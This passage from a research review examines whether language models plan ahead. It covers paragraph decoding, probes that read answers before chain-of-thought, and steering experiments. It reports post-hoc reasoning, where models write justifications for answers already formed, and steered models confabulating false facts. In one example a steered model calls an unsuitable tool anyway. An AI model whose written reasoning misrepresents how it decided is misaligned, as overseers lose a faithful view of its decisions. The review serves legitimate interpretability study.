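Dong and colleagues leave the question of causation to future work. The replacement left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so a model that had linked "pond" with "frog" several words earlier could still use that link. Llama-3 8B, the one model both groups tested, also responded more to the replacement than the other models did. So the experiment shows only that the state the probe reads has little effect on which animal appears.

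### The topic of the next paragraph

Between the next few tokens and the whole response lies the paragraph. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, took the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the blank line between two paragraphs, and tried to reconstruct the paragraph that followed. They did this in two ways:

- They copied the states into a run of the same model that had no other text, and let it write.
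- They trained a linear map from the states to a summary vector, which a separate network then turned back into text.

They compared the reconstructed paragraph with the real one using *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely the vectors for two texts point in the same direction. In the most useful baseline, the model received only the first five tokens of the real paragraph and no hidden states.

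| Source of the paragraph | Similarity to the real one |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.20 |
| Copied states | 0.43 |
| First five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map | 0.55 |
| Full context, written again | 0.82 |

The states at the break were about as informative as a five-token preview. They conveyed the topic much better than the details. Another model rated 76 percent of the paragraphs from the linear map as at least in a related field, but only 3 percent as sharing details with some supporting facts. Copying the states produced fewer paragraphs in a related field (43 percent) but more that shared such details (15 percent).

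A paragraph in the middle of an article about volcanoes is usually followed by another paragraph about volcanoes. A state that recorded only the topic so far would do well on this test, and none of these baselines measures how well.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by changing the topic. One prompt asked for 50 words about cleaning a house and then 50 words about kidney disease, and the other replaced kidney disease with monster trucks. The researchers mixed the model's states at the break between the two passages, taking some layers from the kidney prompt and the rest from the truck prompt. The layers about 60 to 80 percent of the way through the network most influenced which topic the model wrote about.

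They then looked at the tokens around the break in Gemma 2 9B, averaging over 20 pairs of topics. In the ten tokens before the break, text generated from the copied states had a similarity of 0.12 to the second topic. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model does fairly little planning ahead and forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches the blank line.

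If these prompts also named both topics, the user had chosen the second topic before the model started writing. The low figure before the break would then mean that the model retrieved the topic from the prompt when needed, rather than keeping it in every state. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar pattern with rhymes, where Qwen-3 mostly retrieved the sound from earlier text when it was near the end of the line.

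Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the model's states just after the prompt. The subject matched at least moderately in 54 percent of cases, but only 24 percent of the outlines shared even minimal details with the real one. The prompts had already given a title, a vague list of topics and an approximate length, so even the matches on subject are weak evidence of planning. The small Llama model seems to have had no detailed outline at that point, or at least none that a linear map could recover.

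### What would count as changing a planned conclusion

None of these results shows that a model holds a conclusion in advance and writes toward it. For the bridge question, an experiment would have to do roughly this:

1. Change the model's state once, before it starts to write, from a state that leads to "repair" to one that leads to "demolish".
2. Leave the model alone while it writes several paragraphs.
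3. Check that the verdict becomes "demolish", and that the model doesn't merely get confused or refuse to give one.
4. Remove the verdict and the original question, and have a fresh model guess the verdict from the reasons.

The fourth step applies Maar and colleagues' rhyme test to an argument. If the fresh model predicts "demolish", the reasons lead to the new verdict. If it still predicts "repair", the change affected the verdict but not the reasons leading up to it, which is forward planning without backward planning.

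Steering only once avoids the usual problem with steering at every token. The experiment would also need a control that changes the mood of the prompt, because a vector that made the model write more gloomily about old bridges in general might produce gloomy reasons and then a matching verdict that follows from them.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

In the closest existing experiments, a model reasons in writing and then answers a question. The written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, is the passage, and the answer is its conclusion.

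The early evidence came from models' behaviour. In one test by Turpin and colleagues, the right option in the prompt's solved examples was always "(A)", and models often chose (A) for new questions without mentioning the pattern. Maar and colleagues treat such results as implicit planning, but this may be premature. The solved examples stay in the context throughout, so they could bias each sentence of the reasoning slightly toward (A) even if the model had not settled on an answer in advance.

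In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, researchers at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. These edits made no difference on some tasks, but on others the models relied heavily on their written reasoning.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied the hidden states of five tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each question had two possible answers, and the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". They used a probe to measure whether the hidden state at the colon, before any reasoning, pointed toward "yes" or "no". The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B. The last column is the chance that the probe would score a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

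| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

On tasks where reasoning doesn't help, the probe can read the answer almost perfectly in advance. It does worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helps most, and scored only 0.69 to 0.78 there for the other four models. We would expect this if models write out steps for logical deduction because they need them, and for the other tasks because the prompt told them to.

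An answer that a probe can read in advance can still change, though. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with "...", at most 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that led to the wrong answer, more than half the answers on anachronisms changed in every model, even though the probe was nearly perfect on those questions. "Settled" is too strong a word for an answer that a model often drops when the text argues for the other one.

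### Steering the answer, and what happens to the reasons

Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the hidden states while the models reasoned. In one example, the task was to judge whether a statement about Lionel Messi was plausible. When steered toward the wrong answer, the model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that follows. In other cases, the reasoning stayed true but the model still gave the wrong answer.

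Cox and colleagues call the two patterns *confabulation* and *non-entailment*, and the patterns correspond closely to the two halves of planning. In confabulation, the model gives false reasons that support the new answer. This looks like backward planning, because the earlier text now leads to the conclusion. In non-entailment, the model gives true reasons and then an answer they don't support, which looks as if the conclusion changed but the text preparing for it did not.

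Random vectors of the same size also flipped answers, in some cases about half the time, as we would expect from a model guessing between two options. The probe's direction always flipped more answers than the random vectors did. The difference was largest in the bigger models, mainly because random vectors flipped fewer of their answers. In a model trained specifically to reason, neither kind of vector changed many answers.

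Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token after the colon but not at the colon itself, which weakens the experiment. The steering may have pushed the model toward "basketball player" while it was writing, and the answer would then follow from that false statement as usual. So the direction affects the answer, but we don't know whether the opinion present before the model started writing had this effect by itself.

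In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a decision that models make constantly: whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine, or reply directly. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Before the first token of reasoning, linear probes for this decision scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, on the same scale as in the table above.

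Here too, the prompt contains strong clues to the decision. It lists the available tools, and in the main benchmark the list is sometimes empty. A probe that checked only whether a suitable tool existed would predict many of the decisions.

The probes became noticeably worse about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning, but were nearly perfect by the end. This dip is harder to dismiss than the one Dong and colleagues found, because Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position. The decision was harder to read once the model had started reasoning about it. The prediction from before the reasoning matched the one at the end in more than 80 percent of cases, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

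They computed a direction from the models' states before the reasoning, then used it to steer the models toward or away from a tool call. The table shows how often the decision flipped at the strongest setting.

| Benchmark and direction | Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from a call | 49% | 18% | 11% |
| When2Call, toward a call | 62% | 29% | 21% |
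| BFCL, away from a call | 26% | 20% | 58% |
| BFCL, toward a call | 53% | 27% | 79% |

Steering with a direction for an unrelated true/false decision flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to calling tools. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered toward a call, it mentioned the same mismatch, justified the call anyway, and turned the volume up to 100.

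Esakkiraja and colleagues take the results as evidence that models can encode the choice before they deliberate. But if Qwen had fully decided before reasoning, steering should have worked about as well with the reasoning switched off. In every row, it worked better with the reasoning on. The steering again acted throughout, so reasoning gave it many more tokens to act on, and each steered sentence became text that the next one built on. On this reading, a good part of the decision happens during the reasoning.

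Other recent work suggests the answer depends on the model and the task. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues compared several kinds of model on analytical and commonsense questions. Models that had learned to reason by imitating another model relied heavily on their own written reasoning, while ordinary tuned models and other reasoning models often produced theirs after settling on an answer. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports that models from three families record, right after reading each option, how likely it is to be correct.

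*Reasoning Theater*, a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, found that how often a model keeps reasoning after it has its answer depends on the difficulty of the task. Stopping the model once a probe could read the answer saved up to 68 percent of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Stopping early is a practical way to test whether the remaining text contributed to the answer's accuracy.

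### Writing the conclusion down first

A model doesn't have to keep a distant conclusion in its hidden states, because it can print an outline first. For the bridge, the outline might be:

1. What the repair would cost
2. Who still uses the bridge
3. Verdict: repair it

When the model writes the second part, the words "repair it" are already in its context, where attention can access them as easily as any other text. The eventual conclusion now serves as a written instruction, much as end-word seeding puts "apple" in the context before the model writes the sentence. The model still has to choose facts about traffic that lead to the conclusion, but it no longer has to keep track of the conclusion itself.

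Printing the outline also turns an inclination into a choice. Suppose the model's states imply a 0.6 probability of recommending repair. Without an outline, the first paragraph has to suit both verdicts, or it will accidentally make one more likely. Once the software has drawn "repair it", the model can base every later paragraph on that verdict. If one paragraph departs from it, the model can still return to the outline.

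Pochinkov and colleagues asked a model for a paragraph on house cleaning and then one on monster trucks, so their prompt was in effect a two-item outline. The model could apparently write about cleaning without using the second item, then start using it at the blank line between the paragraphs. A model that writes its own outline can work the same way, one paragraph at a time, even if its hidden states never contain a detailed plan for the whole document.

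The 2024 paper LongWriter found that models seldom wrote more than about 2,000 words, however much text they could read. To get longer texts, the researchers had a model outline a main point and a word count for each paragraph, then write the paragraphs in order. This produced coherent texts of more than 20,000 words. But splitting one long request into many short ones would help with length even if the outline were poor, so the gain doesn't measure how well the text built toward its ending.

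Outlines don't help with everything. In Akinfaderin and colleagues' test, five of six models came closer to a requested story length without being told to outline the plot, and in Vasileva's experiments, planning first did not help models satisfy more constraints. Both tests scored requirements that a program can count. An outline ought to help more with the order of an argument or the ending of a story, which are harder to score.

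If the outline for a question like the one about the bridge contains the verdict, the model then writes reasons for a conclusion it has already printed. Turpin and Cox were worried about this, except that here anyone can see it happening. A user who wants the reasons to determine the verdict can ask for an outline that stops before it.
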